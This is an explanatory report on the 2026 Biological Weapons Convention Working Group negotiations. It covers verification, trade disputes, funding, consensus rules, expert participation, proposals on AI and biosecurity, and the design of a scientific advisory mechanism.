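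Meyer was more direct than the draft. After mentioning the AI-designed viruses in his opening remarks of August 2026, he warned that a gap might open between what the technology can do and what governments understand about controlling it. CBW Events quotes him as saying, "Closing that gap is precisely why our work here matters." The measures before delegates would help governments build that understanding, but they contain no rules for AI models or the companies that make them.

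AI was also a popular subject at the lunchtime and early-morning events around the session. UNODA's programme included a 45-minute briefing on what current AI systems can and can't do, with speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The United States and Germany organised another event on using AI tools to carry out the treaty. Neither event was part of the negotiations.

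### Binding rules and the scope of verification

China, Russia and the Non-Aligned Movement want a legally binding protocol, and some delegations argue that no verification system can work without legal force. Others accept a binding core but want to add voluntary measures. Meyer tried to keep both possibilities open in the draft by repeating the 2022 phrase "possible legally-binding measures". In February delegates proposed several changes to the paragraph containing the phrase, and a Dutch diplomat who consulted them concluded that the original was still the best starting point. The United States raised questions about the phrase again in August.

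The dispute over scope is just as important. In February the United States proposed that the new group concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require countries to destroy or convert existing ones. Many delegations resisted. Some want verification to cover "all provisions of the Convention", including the promise of cooperation in Article X, so that countries would also have to answer for refusing exports. Others pointed out that the treaty also prohibits other acts, such as helping anyone else acquire these weapons. India wanted the text to specify that any arrangement would apply equally and without discrimination.

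By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on almost all the points that the future verification group would discuss, using language from Article I. This was progress on an issue that has divided members for decades, though agreeing to admit inspectors would be far harder.

### Trade restrictions

Guthrie considers the argument over trade the hardest one left. Diplomats call the subject "unilateral coercive measures", which mostly means economic and trade sanctions. The argument continues an old dispute over Articles III and X, in which exporters want the final say on sales and importers want a way to challenge refusals. According to the machine transcript published by the United Nations, India, which led the consultations jointly with Norway, described one small-group meeting that had the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany on one side and Cuba, Iran, Belarus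 and China on the other.

The mediators won agreement on one paragraph about transfers by recalling what earlier Review Conferences had accepted. Those conferences noted that states should not use the ban on transferring weapons to restrict peaceful trade, but they also called for effective national export controls, so each side can cite the part it prefers.

On the last afternoon, delegates could not agree on whether the cooperation mechanism's Advisory Group "should", "may" or "will" provide a factual report on strengthening cooperation. The draft said "should", the United States and Germany wanted "may", and Iran wanted "will". Cuba had also asked to replace "challenges" with "obstacles" in a nearby paragraph. The United States said it was concerned about the implications of reporting, probably because a compulsory report on obstacles could become a regular public record of refused exports.

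### Money from outside the membership

The Netherlands argued in August that the cooperation fund must be able to accept money from the European Union, which is not a state party, and indicated that it would probably not contribute separately if the fund could not. The United States objected to wording that would allow contributions from anyone other than states parties. Everyone else who spoke on the point favoured a wider pool of donors. CBW Events reports that the United States did not explain its concerns clearly and that its stance appeared to be a change of policy.

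Large donors also want some influence over how the fund spends their money. A February proposal would let a state party observe the Steering Group if it gave more than 10% of the annual target, and other donors if they gave more than 20%. Some delegations thought this would give funders too much power, while others feared that donors would stay away without it. Russia raised its usual objection to letting observers speak at BWC meetings. Canada and South Africa led consultations on the fund in August but did not reach consensus.

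### Consensus and the annual meeting

Meyer set aside two disputes at the start of the August session so they would not hold up everything else. One is whether the new bodies should also decide by consensus. Supporters say agreement among all members is the basis of multilateral work. Opponents say it gives each state a veto, and some delegates worry about applying it to scientific reports, where experts may legitimately disagree. On the last day, Germany wanted brackets around the words "by consensus" in a paragraph on the advisory mechanism, and Russia responded by rejecting the whole compromise text in favour of Meyer's earlier version.

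The rule has benefited different governments at different times. Guthrie points out that it also halted the protocol talks in 2001, when the United States said it could not accept the outcome, although several other delegations wanted to continue.

The other dispute is about what the annual Meeting of States Parties may decide. Some members want it to take decisions that keep the treaty up to date, while others would leave these powers to the Review Conference. The Review Conference meets only about every five years, and a new AI model could change the risk sooner. In 2016 the Review Conference failed to agree on a work programme and passed the job to the next annual meeting, which completed it. A stronger annual meeting could also act when the Review Conference fails to agree, but only if its members can first agree on their rules of procedure.

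### The Tianjin guidelines and overseas laboratories

The Tianjin guidelines, named after the Chinese city, are voluntary advice on writing codes of conduct for scientists. Delegates disagree about how strongly the text should support them. An early text "endorsed" the guidelines, the October 2025 draft "welcomed" them, and the version before delegates in August "acknowledged" them. China said it would accept nothing weaker. Iran suggested the weaker "take note", which India also used about the OPCW's report on AI. The United States proposed deleting the sentence, but Russia opposed the deletion.

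Russia has also proposed that the confidence-building reports cover overseas military laboratories. Such a requirement would probably most affect American programmes, the target of Russia's complaints about Ukraine. In August Russia pressed for wording to ensure that existing proposals, including its own, would be considered. Peru brokered a text that balances proposed changes to the reports with other voluntary transparency measures, and delegates agreed to it on the final afternoon.

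The entire section on confidence-building is now green, but members have not necessarily accepted Russia's proposal. The October draft would have sent ideas of this kind to a review starting at the Tenth Review Conference, where any state could still oppose them.

### Why 93.5% is less than it sounds

The 93.5% figure measures the amount of text, so a paragraph on website maintenance can count as much as one on inspections. The two words "by consensus" barely affect the figure, but they could decide whether a new body can ever act. Meyer gave a higher figure, 98.2%, by also counting text in brackets, which by definition somebody disputes. He compared the talks to climbing in the Himalayas, where the last steps are the problem.

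Agreed paragraphs also depend on the ones that remain open. On the last day of the August session, the United States declined to turn a paragraph on cooperation green because related points were still in brackets and it wanted to consider them all together. Any government that dislikes the final wording on trade can likewise reject the whole report, and it loses nothing by having accepted the other paragraphs. The yellow part is even less secure, as Meyer found on the first day.

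Progress was quick in 2026 partly because delegates dealt with the easier paragraphs first. The agreed share rose by 15 percentage points in one week in February. Meyer warned then that the rest might be the hardest part and that it needed political choices more than clarification. For some of these choices, diplomats in Geneva need instructions from their capitals.

Guthrie writes that the vast majority of delegations support the draft's general direction and that two, Iran and Russia, have raised objections in recent sessions. Ministers from the two countries met a week before the August session and promised closer cooperation in several forums, including the BWC. But persuading Iran and Russia alone would not be enough to reach agreement, because Guthrie's daily reports show that the United States also differed from other delegations on several points, such as outside donors and a commitment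 to regional and gender balance among the scientific experts.

### What could happen in December

If delegates agree on the full report, it will go to the Tenth Review Conference, or to a special conference if members request one sooner. The new bodies could then begin work within a year or two. Last-minute agreement is quite possible, since governments often hold back concessions until the final days of a negotiation. Meyer also planned informal consultations in the autumn, and several of the mediators said they would continue their own.

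The practical arrangements for December are slightly worse than they were in August. The small groups did well that week in August partly because they had meeting rooms one floor below the main hall. Earlier sessions in the temporary Tempus Building had no such rooms, and UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists that building as the December venue.

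Members could try to adopt only part of the package, most plausibly the two mechanisms, and leave verification for later. But Russia blocked a similar plan in 2024, and states that want binding verification would lose some of their leverage. Extending the talks would also be difficult. The Working Group's allotted meeting time runs out in 2026, and Guthrie expects many states to be reluctant to spend another four years on a process that might produce nothing.

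Bencini, who was leaving Geneva, was optimistic in his farewell speech in August, but he warned delegates that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". He said members would be back where they were in 2021, before the conference that created the Working Group, because he did not think they would repeat the effort. He said he hoped the warning would encourage flexibility, so it was partly an attempt to influence the talks, but it is still a serious judgement because he knows how hard the original mandate was to get.

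A few individual delegates have begun to ask whether another forum would work better, and Guthrie names the 1925 Geneva Protocol as the obvious choice. Its members could discuss how to investigate alleged attacks and what scientific advice investigators need. The protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so they would not have to balance each security measure with one on cooperation. Developing states might stay away for that reason. The protocol also bans only the use of biological weapons, so it would offer no obvious way to examine a laboratory suspected of designing or making them.

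## How do outside experts get a hearing under the Biological Weapons Convention?

The delegates who return to Geneva in December will mostly be diplomats, and they have to settle rules for reviewing science, sharing laboratory skills and discussing inspections. Scientists, companies and charities can advise them, but the BWC has no single formal process for hearing outsiders, and nobody is required to collect their advice or answer it. Outsiders use whatever channels are open, most of which are much better for informing diplomats than for changing the text they negotiate.

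### Badges, speeches and lunchtime events

The rules of procedure divide participants who do not represent a state party into classes, which the BWC Working Group listed in the October 2025 draft of its report. A state that has signed but not ratified the treaty can take part but cannot join in decisions. Other states can attend as observers, and international organisations can apply to be an "Observer Agency". Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and research institutes attend under a separate rule. According to UNODA, thirty of them came to the Meeting of States Parties in December 2025, and six bodies applied for observer status.

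At the start of a session, members decide who may observe. *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025) records this decision as one of a few brief formalities at the Working Group's December session. But the decision needs consensus, and Russia has repeatedly objected to the role of observers.

An NGO with a badge can attend public meetings but cannot join the debate. In April 2022, as members prepared for the last Review Conference, 50 groups and individual states and one observer agency made statements in the general debate. Ten NGOs spoke in a separate informal session, according to SIPRI. Speakers in that session can reach many delegations at once but cannot propose amendments. NGOs are not guaranteed a slot, because members must first adopt a programme, which they failed to do in December 2025.

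The chair can invite guests to brief delegates. The October draft's passage on past briefings mentions only intergovernmental organisations. Paragraph 14 would go further by asking the ISU to seek the views of a regionally balanced set of scientists, possibly in panels with "international scientific entities". The International Science Council, a worldwide federation of scientific organisations with its own expert group, would be an obvious source of speakers. The ISU would have to do this "within existing mandates and available resources", and it has only a handful of staff.

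Side events are the easiest way for outside experts to get a hearing. UNODA listed 12 of them for the five days of the August 2026 session, counting an exhibition of posters by young fellows. All took place before the morning meeting or over lunch, so delegates could attend without missing negotiations. At least two events overlapped every day, however, so delegates had to choose between them. On Thursday morning, for example, a one-person delegation that went to hear speakers from OpenAI and Anthropic missed a session on the people who keep laboratories safe.

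Two of the August events also took online registrations, and the UN streams the public meetings. Webinars and streams help scientists without a travel budget, but remote viewers cannot talk to delegates in person afterwards.

Developing countries can get help with travel. According to CBW Events, the ISU's sponsorship programme brought 33 experts in August, with money from Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Britain and the EU.

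An expert has most influence as a member of a national delegation. Delegates can enter the closed meetings and object to a sentence while it is still on the screen, but they give up their independence because they speak for their government. UNODA's programme lists Peter Ahabwe Babigumira, a Ugandan public health specialist, on three panels that week. On the last afternoon, when only delegates could object, Meyer gave the floor to "Peter, Uganda", very probably the same man. According to the UN's machine transcript, he told the meeting that Uganda has many disease outbreaks and that he would be shocked if others discussed them without Ugandans present.

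### When the doors close

The public meeting on Wednesday 19 August lasted less than 11 minutes, judging by the recording listed in the United Nations' *5th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*. Delegates then spent most of the next three days in Meyer's closed small groups.

One of the groups was working out how the proposed scientific advisory mechanism should report and who should sit on it. On the Thursday, while that group was still at work, the ISU and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, held a lunchtime event on the same subject. The speakers included Andrea Leisewitz of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. People who knew how such bodies work could therefore explain it to delegates at the event, but they could not join the meetings where delegates were writing the rules.

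Negotiators have good reason to meet in private, where a diplomat can test a concession without seeing it reported the next day. Because the groups met privately, even Guthrie had to rely largely on what their facilitators told the full meeting and on conversations with delegates.

The closed groups shut out some governments too. Australia told the meeting on Friday that it was seeing one compromise text for the first time because its delegation could not be in every room. Spain had missed the drafting of a paragraph on gender balance and disliked the result. An expert who spent months persuading a small delegation could not be sure that any of its members would be in the group drafting the relevant text.

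### Who counts as a stakeholder?

In 2022 UNIDIR asked a range of people outside the delegations what they had already done that could help the BWC, what more their field could do, and what states should do or avoid (Revill, Zhang and Garzón Maceda, *Stakeholder perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2022).

The seven contributions show how loosely people use the word "stakeholder". Two came from companies, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals and the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks. Synthetic biologists, who design and build genetic systems, wrote from Britain and Uganda. The others came from a federation of biosafety associations, an African consortium on emerging diseases and a UN institute that studies crime. None came from a company that builds language models. The editors called the collection a first step and did not claim it was comprehensive.

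In their chapter with Filippa Lentzos, Sean Ekins and Fabio Urbina of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals admitted that the company had been "only dimly aware" of disarmament treaties until Spiez Laboratory invited it to speak. That invitation led to the exercise with 40,000 molecules. They asked states to promote existing codes of conduct and support training, so that people who use AI to find drugs learn to recognise dangerous uses.

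For their own field they suggested guidelines on AI, informal reviews of one another's safety procedures, and red-teaming, in which testers try to misuse a system to find its weaknesses. They wanted only well-known groups with a clearly defined role to do this testing. They also openly acknowledged that the industry had its own reasons to prevent misuse. If somebody used such software to make a weapon, the whole industry's reputation would suffer, and governments might respond with rules that stopped legitimate research.

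Paul Freemont of Imperial College London recalled that synthetic biology had attracted the attention of security officials in the mid-2000s, and that one BWC member had worried that small groups or even individuals might make the Ebola and smallpox viruses. Scientists and law enforcement officers began to talk, and researchers got a contact for reporting concerns. Freemont thought this was a success that few people had noticed. He was less sure that newer start-ups and cloud laboratories were getting the same attention. He mainly asked states not to let political tension destroy scientific collaboration.

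The other requests were more modest. Geoffrey Otim, founder of SynBio Africa, asked states to bring regional projects together and help adapt training materials to local conditions. Stephanie Norlock of the International Federation of Biosafety Associations wanted biosafety professionals to contribute regularly to BWC discussions. Alexander Hamilton, from the crime institute, favoured more systematic monitoring of new science. Ryan Morhard of Ginkgo, who had served on the American delegation to the convention while working for the US health department, called for a global pathogen monitoring system, which his industry could expect to help build.

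Most of the ideas that Revill and colleagues summarize concern training, networks and contact between professions, and none is a proposal for inspections. One explanation is that people propose what they know how to supply, so a biosafety trainer proposes training. States that want to hear about verification will therefore have to invite people who work on it. One of the ideas, a systematic review of science and technology, appears in the Working Group's draft as the advisory mechanism. But several governments already wanted such a body, so the collection deserves little credit for its inclusion.

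### What happened to the AI proposals of January 2026

A later UNIDIR panel dealt specifically with AI, and its three members put their recommendations in writing in January 2026. In *Panelists' Recommendations*, the biosecurity specialist Cassidy Nelson named the paragraphs she wanted to change, which outside experts often neglect to do. Her paragraph numbers match the Working Group's draft of October 2025. Otim and the third panellist, Sana Zakaria, named no paragraphs, so the table gives those closest to their recommendations.

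| Proposal | Paragraph in the October 2025 draft | Change sought |
|---|---|---|
| Digital verification exercise (Nelson) | Annex I, 26: voluntary trials of verification measures | Encourage trials that apply AI to public information and trade data |
| Computing as cooperation (Nelson) | Annex II, Appendix I, 3(c): exchange of technology, equipment and materials | Count cloud computing and secure access to AI models as assistance |
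| Codes for AI engineers (Nelson) | Annex I, 8 and 9: voluntary codes of conduct | Name professionals in AI and computational biology |
| AI as the first subject of scientific review (Nelson) | Annex III, Appendix I, 2: broad themes for the advisory mechanism | Choose AI and the life sciences when creating the mechanism |
| Safety framework for biological design tools (Otim) | Closest: Annex I, 13, on national measures against misuse | Agree on filters, levels of access and audits |
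| Timely scientific reporting (Zakaria) | Closest: Annex III, Appendix I, 4, on distributing findings | Share findings early enough to guide cooperation and close security gaps |

The **digital exercise** would need the least agreement. Paragraph 26 lets each government choose what it tries out, so a willing state could run Nelson's version without new wording. Past trials have been physical, such as mock inspections. In hers, the organisers would presumably hide signs of an invented weapons programme in public information and trade records, and teams using AI would look for them. Nelson argues for it because nobody has to arrange a site visit. The organisers would also need to count how many innocent laboratories the software flagged, since software that flags every laboratory will always include the guilty one.

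Her proposal on **computing** reinterprets Article X's promise to exchange "equipment", which people usually take to mean things like pipettes and sequencing machines. Nelson argues that many countries mainly lack the specialised chips that AI runs on. Donors could pay for cloud computing time, or for credits to use an AI model that stays on its developer's servers. The recipients could then do advanced biology without anybody shipping hardware or publishing a sensitive model.

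Credits are a clever fit with the treaty, but they might not satisfy the states that complain most about refused exports. A laboratory can keep a sequencing machine it receives, whereas a company can cancel a login overnight. The company might also be able to see what the scientists ask. A government that already distrusts export controls could reasonably distrust credits for both reasons.

The amendment on **codes of conduct** is small. The draft already encourages codes for "relevant national professionals", which a government could read as including programmers. Nelson wanted the text to name programmers because many AI engineers have no biosecurity training and may not realise that "relevant" covers them. She also wanted states to encourage codes for training and releasing biological AI models.

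Nelson's request about the first theme matters more. Under the October draft, the Review Conference would choose broad themes by consensus, and the annual meetings could assign specific topics only within them. If the first choice left out AI, members might have to wait about five years for another chance to add it. Nelson argued that "AI model updates happen in weeks, while our diplomatic cycles take years."

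**Otim's framework** is the most ambitious item. It would set common expectations for safety filters, access to the riskier tools, "red-zone" capabilities and audits of developers, and it would help poorer regions get access to protected tools. To write it, 189 states that already have trouble agreeing on words such as "should" and "may" would have to agree on which biological capabilities are too dangerous to release. The proposal included no suggested paragraph, so a sympathetic delegate would also have had to draft the text from scratch.

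Zakaria, by contrast, wrote in the Working Group's own style, beginning "States Parties are encouraged". Under the October draft, the ISU "may" distribute the advisory mechanism's findings, but Zakaria wanted timely and transparent reporting so that a country could find gaps in its own controls and ask for help.

The proposals arrived late. CBW Events' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group*, a catalogue of documents, lists 12 versions of the draft report between 16 January and 27 August 2026. The paragraph numbers soon changed. Two verification paragraphs numbered 22 and 23 in October were 16 and 17 by February, according to CBW Events, so a delegate who looked up Nelson's "paragraph 26" would probably have found different text. By then members had also agreed, at least informally, on more than half of the text, and reopening an agreed paragraph loses goodwill.

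The only change that can be traced with confidence went against Nelson, weakening the draft's support for the Tianjin guidelines, which she wanted to build on. On 21 August delegates agreed on a paragraph listing topics for the mechanism's review group to discuss, which is close to the first theme she had requested. Guthrie does not report that this paragraph mentions AI. In his six reports on the August session, AI comes up only in Meyer's opening remarks. A small group could have added something without Guthrie hearing of it, but there is no sign that a government adopted any of the six proposals as its own.

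### The Tianjin guidelines

The history of the Tianjin guidelines shows how outside advice can get into a draft. In 2006 BWC members recognised the importance of codes of conduct. Work on a model code for scientists began in 2015, and China and Pakistan submitted a working paper in 2016, according to a later paper on the UN website. Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University then developed the text with other scientists, and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, endorsed it in 2021.

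The ten guidelines are voluntary advice for scientists and their institutions. They cover ethical standards, the law, responsible research, respect for the people and animals involved, research management, training, publication, public engagement, institutions' role and international cooperation. Under the guidelines, biologists should think about misuse at every stage of a project and weigh the possible harm before publishing, and institutions should provide training and oversight.

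The guidelines have no enforcement mechanism, and a scientist working on a secret weapons programme would ignore them. They are useful for people who mean no harm but have never considered how their work could be misused, as was the case at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals. Much of the advice also applies to AI. Someone training a biological model can ask who might misuse it, just as a virologist can about an experiment. But the guidelines were written for laboratories and don't specifically address whether to publish a model that anyone could then copy and alter.

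The guidelines had advantages that the January proposals lacked. Two governments sponsored the idea early, Chinese and American universities worked on it together, and they had years to find wording that few people could object to. Yet in August, states were still disputing the reference to the guidelines. A detailed framework for AI developers will therefore need more support than this bland voluntary code did.

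### Meetings outside the treaty

Some preparatory work takes place in dialogues where no diplomat has to defend a national position. In the one run by INHR and CNAS, for example, specialists proposed expert support for BWC members, an idea that overlaps with the advisory mechanism. Four of the 15 organisations that endorsed the proposals are from mainland China, so delegates who favour the mechanism can point to Chinese and American specialists who agree with them.

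The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, runs the AIxBio Global Forum, which brings together AI developers, scientists and policy specialists to discuss safeguards for biological AI tools. Such forums can work out technical details that the Working Group has no time for. But they cannot commit governments to anything, and governments that did not take part may see no reason to accept their conclusions.

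On the first day of the August session, UNODA and AI Safety Asia, one of the organisations that had endorsed the INHR text, offered diplomats a 90-minute simulation called "Outbreak Unknown". Teams had to manage a fast-moving health emergency with incomplete information and competing priorities. Participants needed no technical background, and a discussion afterwards linked the exercise to debates under the BWC.

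Diplomats can learn more from a simulation than from a lecture about why an investigation needs a laboratory network in place before a crisis starts. But the people who write the scenario decide how dangerous the AI is and what the attackers can do. If they assume that a chatbot can guide a beginner through every step to an outbreak, players may leave believing it, although Hong's laboratory trial gives reason to doubt it. Organisers could reduce this problem by telling players which parts of the scenario are based on experiments and which are guesses.

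### Whom do the experts answer to?

Outside experts may answer to an employer, a funder or nobody, whereas diplomats answer to a ministry. This difference came up in August, when delegates discussed conflicts of interest in the proposed advisory mechanism. They asked what would happen to a member who hid a conflict, and whether the government that had nominated the person would share the blame, but they did not settle either question.

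Guthrie, who has served on advisory committees, says experts take such declarations seriously because they could lose future posts and funding over a false one. That is probably true of those who hope to be invited again. Side events lack even this safeguard. UNODA's programme lists the speakers' employers but only occasionally who paid.

A few funders provide much of the money for this work. The Effective Giving Foundation provided project funding for UNIDIR's collection, Founders Pledge supported the INHR and CNAS dialogue, and the EU funds the series that included the simulation. The organisers disclosed all of this, and there is no evidence that a donor dictated a conclusion. But donors influence which questions get attention. The INHR and CNAS group focused on disasters that could affect the whole world, while a health ministry that deals with outbreaks every year might have started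 with diagnostic tests.

The October draft would have made some of this influence a right, because large donors allowed to observe the cooperation mechanism's Steering Group could also have spoken there. But most people wanting to observe the scientific advisory mechanism, including uninvited experts, would have needed its chair's written approval and could have submitted their views only in writing.

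Openness also creates information hazards, meaning that a true fact can do harm if the wrong person learns it. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals and two disarmament experts published the company's exercise after several rounds of review, and the article still drew worldwide attention to a possible misuse. This danger is a good reason to keep methods out of public panels but a weak one for excluding experts altogether, because diplomats seldom need a method. To decide whether AI should be the first theme for review, they need to know how strong the evidence is and who disagrees with it.

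The experts who reach Geneva do not come evenly from the countries at risk. Panama's delegate argued in August that Latin America's vulnerabilities differ from those of Africa or Europe, and that regions without experts on the new body might have their problems overlooked. The 33 sponsored places help, but Babigumira appeared on three panels, which suggests that organisers keep turning to the same few people. Adding more side events would make this worse. Paying for a second delegate from a small country would probably help more, since the two delegates could attend different closed groups at the same time.

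AI developers were also scarce. UNODA's programme lists them at only one event, the Thursday briefing, and no one on that panel came from the groups that build specialised genome models.

AI companies have an interest in how governments see their products, so their account of what a model can do needs checking. Their attendance is still useful because they hold test results and usage records that no delegation has. Delegates would learn more if organisers had the developers present alongside independent testers of the same models, and gave them longer than a 45-minute slot before the morning session.

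## What would a standing scientific advisory body do?

The BWC has no permanent source of scientific advice. Delegates' knowledge of AI therefore depends largely on which side events they attended and whether their governments employ specialists. Under Article XII, members must take new science into account when they review how the treaty is working, but these reviews happen only about every five years. The last Review Conference was already meeting when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

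Governments can submit scientific papers between review conferences, but few do. Only twelve states parties and the Non-Aligned Movement submitted papers on science or scientific advice between the Eighth and Ninth Review Conferences, according to *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Forman, Stevance and Popovici, 2025). States parties also held annual Meetings of Experts in that period. Each meeting had to prepare a factual report for the annual Meeting of States Parties and reach any conclusions by consensus (United Nations, 2019). National delegations attended these meetings, whereas members of the proposed advisory body would serve as individuals.

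### From a topic to a decision

The scientific advisory mechanism would have two permanent parts. Every state party could nominate one expert to the Review Group, and a Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would write the detailed advice. This design, which diplomats call a hybrid, gives every state party a seat in the Review Group while keeping the committee small enough to draft a report.

Suppose members wanted advice on AI tools that design proteins. Under the BWC Working Group's draft of October 2025, parts of which delegates have since changed, the Review Conference would first have to choose a broad theme that covered AI. The annual meeting, say in December 2028, could then assign protein design as a specific topic. The experts could also propose the topic themselves.

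The Review Group would meet for four days within the next 90 days, by about mid-March 2029, and produce a general review. The Reporting Committee would then hold two three-day meetings and use that review to write its findings and recommendations. If it needed people who build such tools, it could propose a temporary working group of up to 15 members, including outsiders. Governments would approve the working group through a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects before a deadline. The working group would also need a source of funding.

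The annual meeting would receive the report in December 2029, a year after asking for it. Members could act on it or ignore it, because the mechanism would have no power over policy. The ISU could also send the findings to national contact points, so a health ministry could use them without waiting for agreement in Geneva. Forman and colleagues warn that international advisory bodies often have little access to national decision-makers. Much would therefore depend on whether delegates pass the advice on to their governments.

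Ten days of formal meetings a year is very little for a subject as large as AI. In August 2026 delegates agreed that the Reporting Committee could also meet informally online as often as necessary, according to the machine transcript of the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*. They wanted the formal meetings of both the committee and the Review Group to be in person in Geneva. The October draft had allowed Review Group experts to take part remotely, and it covered participation costs only for committee members. If the funding is still limited to the committee, a poor country could have a place in the Review Group but be unable to pay to send an expert.

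### A trial run on AI

The InterAcademy Partnership and the US National Academies tested the hybrid design with AI as the subject. On 14 November 2023 they simulated the open group with two online meetings, timed to suit different parts of the world. More than 75 experts from 40 countries took part, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Towards a Scientific Advisory Body for the Biological Weapons Convention*. The smaller committee met in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024, with 38 participants from 32 countries. The organisers invited another 20 people to observe online.

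The InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024) reports that the Trieste participants considered language models and biological design tools highly relevant to the BWC. They thought protein design was immediately relevant because somebody might use it to design toxins. But, like the National Academies a year later, they stressed that somebody still has to make whatever AI designs. They knew of no reported attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI.

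They also listed possible benefits, such as screening DNA orders, tracing the source of an attack and warning of outbreaks earlier. They discussed how tight controls on access to AI tools might reduce misuse but also limit the cooperation promised under Article X. The participants suggested that a future advisory body write an introduction to AI for BWC members, with examples of what the tools can and cannot do, and keep AI as a standing item on its agenda.

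Some of this is now out of date. The experts in Trieste listed several limits of design tools, including that protein design did not scale up to more complex systems such as viruses. Scientists have since used AI to design working bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They used genome models, not protein design tools, so the experts' statement may still be literally true, but a diplomat who relied on it today would be badly misled. The experts did expect some limits to ease over time. But if BWC members had adopted the experts' findings as official advice, the next scheduled review would have been in 2027.

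In the InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024), the organisers judged the procedure separately. They had planned one meeting but added a second because one could not test a two-part design. They concluded that both parts were useful and that this hybrid was more than a political compromise. The evidence for this is mixed. The online meetings were supposed to narrow the subject, yet the Trieste participants still discussed four very broad questions: how AI could help or harm biotechnology and international cooperation, and how it could help or harm security.

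The practical lessons are more convincing. Participants wore tags with their own names to show that they did not represent a country. The organisers found that they needed AI specialists and social scientists as well as biologists, and that getting visas for an international group took effort. They also had to balance openness to observers with the privacy people need to speak freely. Jonathan Forman, a scientist, drafted the report overnight and revised it as the meeting went on. The organisers thought an established board would need about a month.

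The trial avoided the steps that governments are most likely to fight over. The organisers chose the topic and invited the participants, whereas BWC members would have to agree on both. The participants endorsed the report only informally and did not try to write recommendations. They did not have to decide, for instance, whether countries should restrict the release of some biological AI models. One government might see such a restriction as a safeguard, while another might see it as a disguised export control. One of the rapporteurs was a scientist from the Pasteur Institute of Iran, and Forman worked at an American national laboratory. It is encouraging that they could produce a report together, although neither government had anything at stake.

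The organisers were also assessing their own exercise when they called it "compelling evidence" that such a mechanism is feasible and beneficial. The exercise is good evidence that experts from many countries can hold a useful discussion in this format, but weak evidence of a benefit to the treaty, because no government had to use the advice. Forman was later lead author of the International Science Council's paper in favour of the mechanism, so the paper and the trial are not fully independent support for it.

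### Appointment, dissent and independence

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board also has 25 members, whom the director-general appoints from government nominees. They serve in a personal capacity for rotating terms, with an informal balance of regions and of men and women, according to UNIDIR's (2026) account of the dialogue on scientific advice it held with the ISU during the August session. The UN Secretary-General set up his own board in 2023 and chose its members. It combines outside scientists with senior scientists from the UN system.

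No BWC official has comparable authority. Under the October draft, the Review Conference would appoint the Reporting Committee after consulting governments. Because the conference decides by consensus, a government could block a scientist it disliked or hold up the whole list until its own candidate was on it. But governments might have more trust in a committee they had all accepted than in one chosen by a single official. The draft also limits membership to citizens of states parties. Because Israel is not a party, an Israeli AI specialist could not join even a temporary working group, although the group's chair could invite that person to contribute.

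Speakers at UNIDIR's dialogue said that when scientists disagree, openly recording the dissent can be more useful than forcing agreement. The October draft seems to reflect this view, since both bodies would adopt their reports by consensus, "including different and any minority views". But it isn't clear what consensus would require. Suppose 24 committee members conclude that a new kind of model makes it much easier to alter a virus, and one disagrees. If consensus means only that everyone accepts the report as a fair account of both views, the report can be published with the dissent recorded. If everyone must approve publication, the dissenter can block the report, and so can a government with enough influence over that person.

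Independence from governments would be hard to secure through rules alone, because the same governments would nominate the experts and fund the mechanism. The October draft allowed members from universities, industry, and defence and military organisations. A scientist employed by a defence ministry may give honest advice in a personal capacity but would still depend on the ministry for a job.

According to UNIDIR's summary, the experience of the Secretary-General's board is that scientific advice has an effect only after somebody puts it in terms diplomats understand. The speakers recommended short briefs and informal conversations between scientists and delegates. Forman and colleagues make a similar suggestion, citing the OPCW's "Science for Diplomats" events.

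### What delegates settled in August 2026

The longest argument about reporting came on 18 August. Russia, Iran and Cuba opposed sending annual reports to the Meeting of States Parties. Britain objected that holding five annual reports for one conference would seriously undermine a body meant to advise on emerging science. Panama noted that nobody expected cooperation projects to wait five years for approval. Russia later pointed out that Article XII assigns the review of new science to the Review Conference.

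A small group led by Pakistan found a compromise the next day. According to CBW Events, the Review Group will report to states parties every year, and the Review Conference will receive a compilation of five years' work. The compromise doesn't settle which meeting should discuss the annual report, because the powers of the Meeting of States Parties are still in dispute.

The new wording also appears to send the committee's reports through the Review Group, as Iran had requested. Germany had pointed out that the group could not consider a report in time if the Reporting Committee finished its work after the group had met. Under the October timetable the group meets first, so a report could wait for months unless members change the order or add a meeting.

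| Issue | Position after the August session |
|---|---|
| Annual reports | Agreed, but not which meeting discusses them |
| Temporary working groups | Agreed: members may set them up "for a specific time" |
| Topics for the Review Group | Agreed |
| Replacing committee members | Agreed: states parties meet informally to choose |
| Chair and two vice-chairs | Mostly agreed, with two phrases in dispute |
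| Conflicts of interest | No agreement reported |
| Geographical and gender balance | Open |
| The words "by consensus" | Open |

The agreement on topics could make it easier to get AI discussed. In the version that Meyer read out on 18 August, the Review Group would discuss topics assigned by the Review Conference and "any additional topic" that states parties approve. Delegates accepted the paragraph three days later, according to the United Nations transcript. Members who failed to get AI into the first set of topics might not have to wait five years to try again, although a single objection could probably still stop them.

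The **chair and vice-chairs**, together called the bureau, would lead both bodies. Under the October draft, the Meeting of States Parties would normally appoint them. By August, the text had the Review Group choosing them from among its own members, so the choice depends less on the dispute over the annual meeting's powers. One of the two remaining phrases concerns consensus.

Delegates argued about conflicts of interest for much of one afternoon. Canada's representative, who has a scientific background, said that scientists routinely declare their interests and that a declaration is not a punishment. The United States added that experienced people often have such interests, and that governments need to know about them to judge the advice. France wanted experts to declare their interests before appointment, and Peru wanted them to keep doing so throughout their terms.

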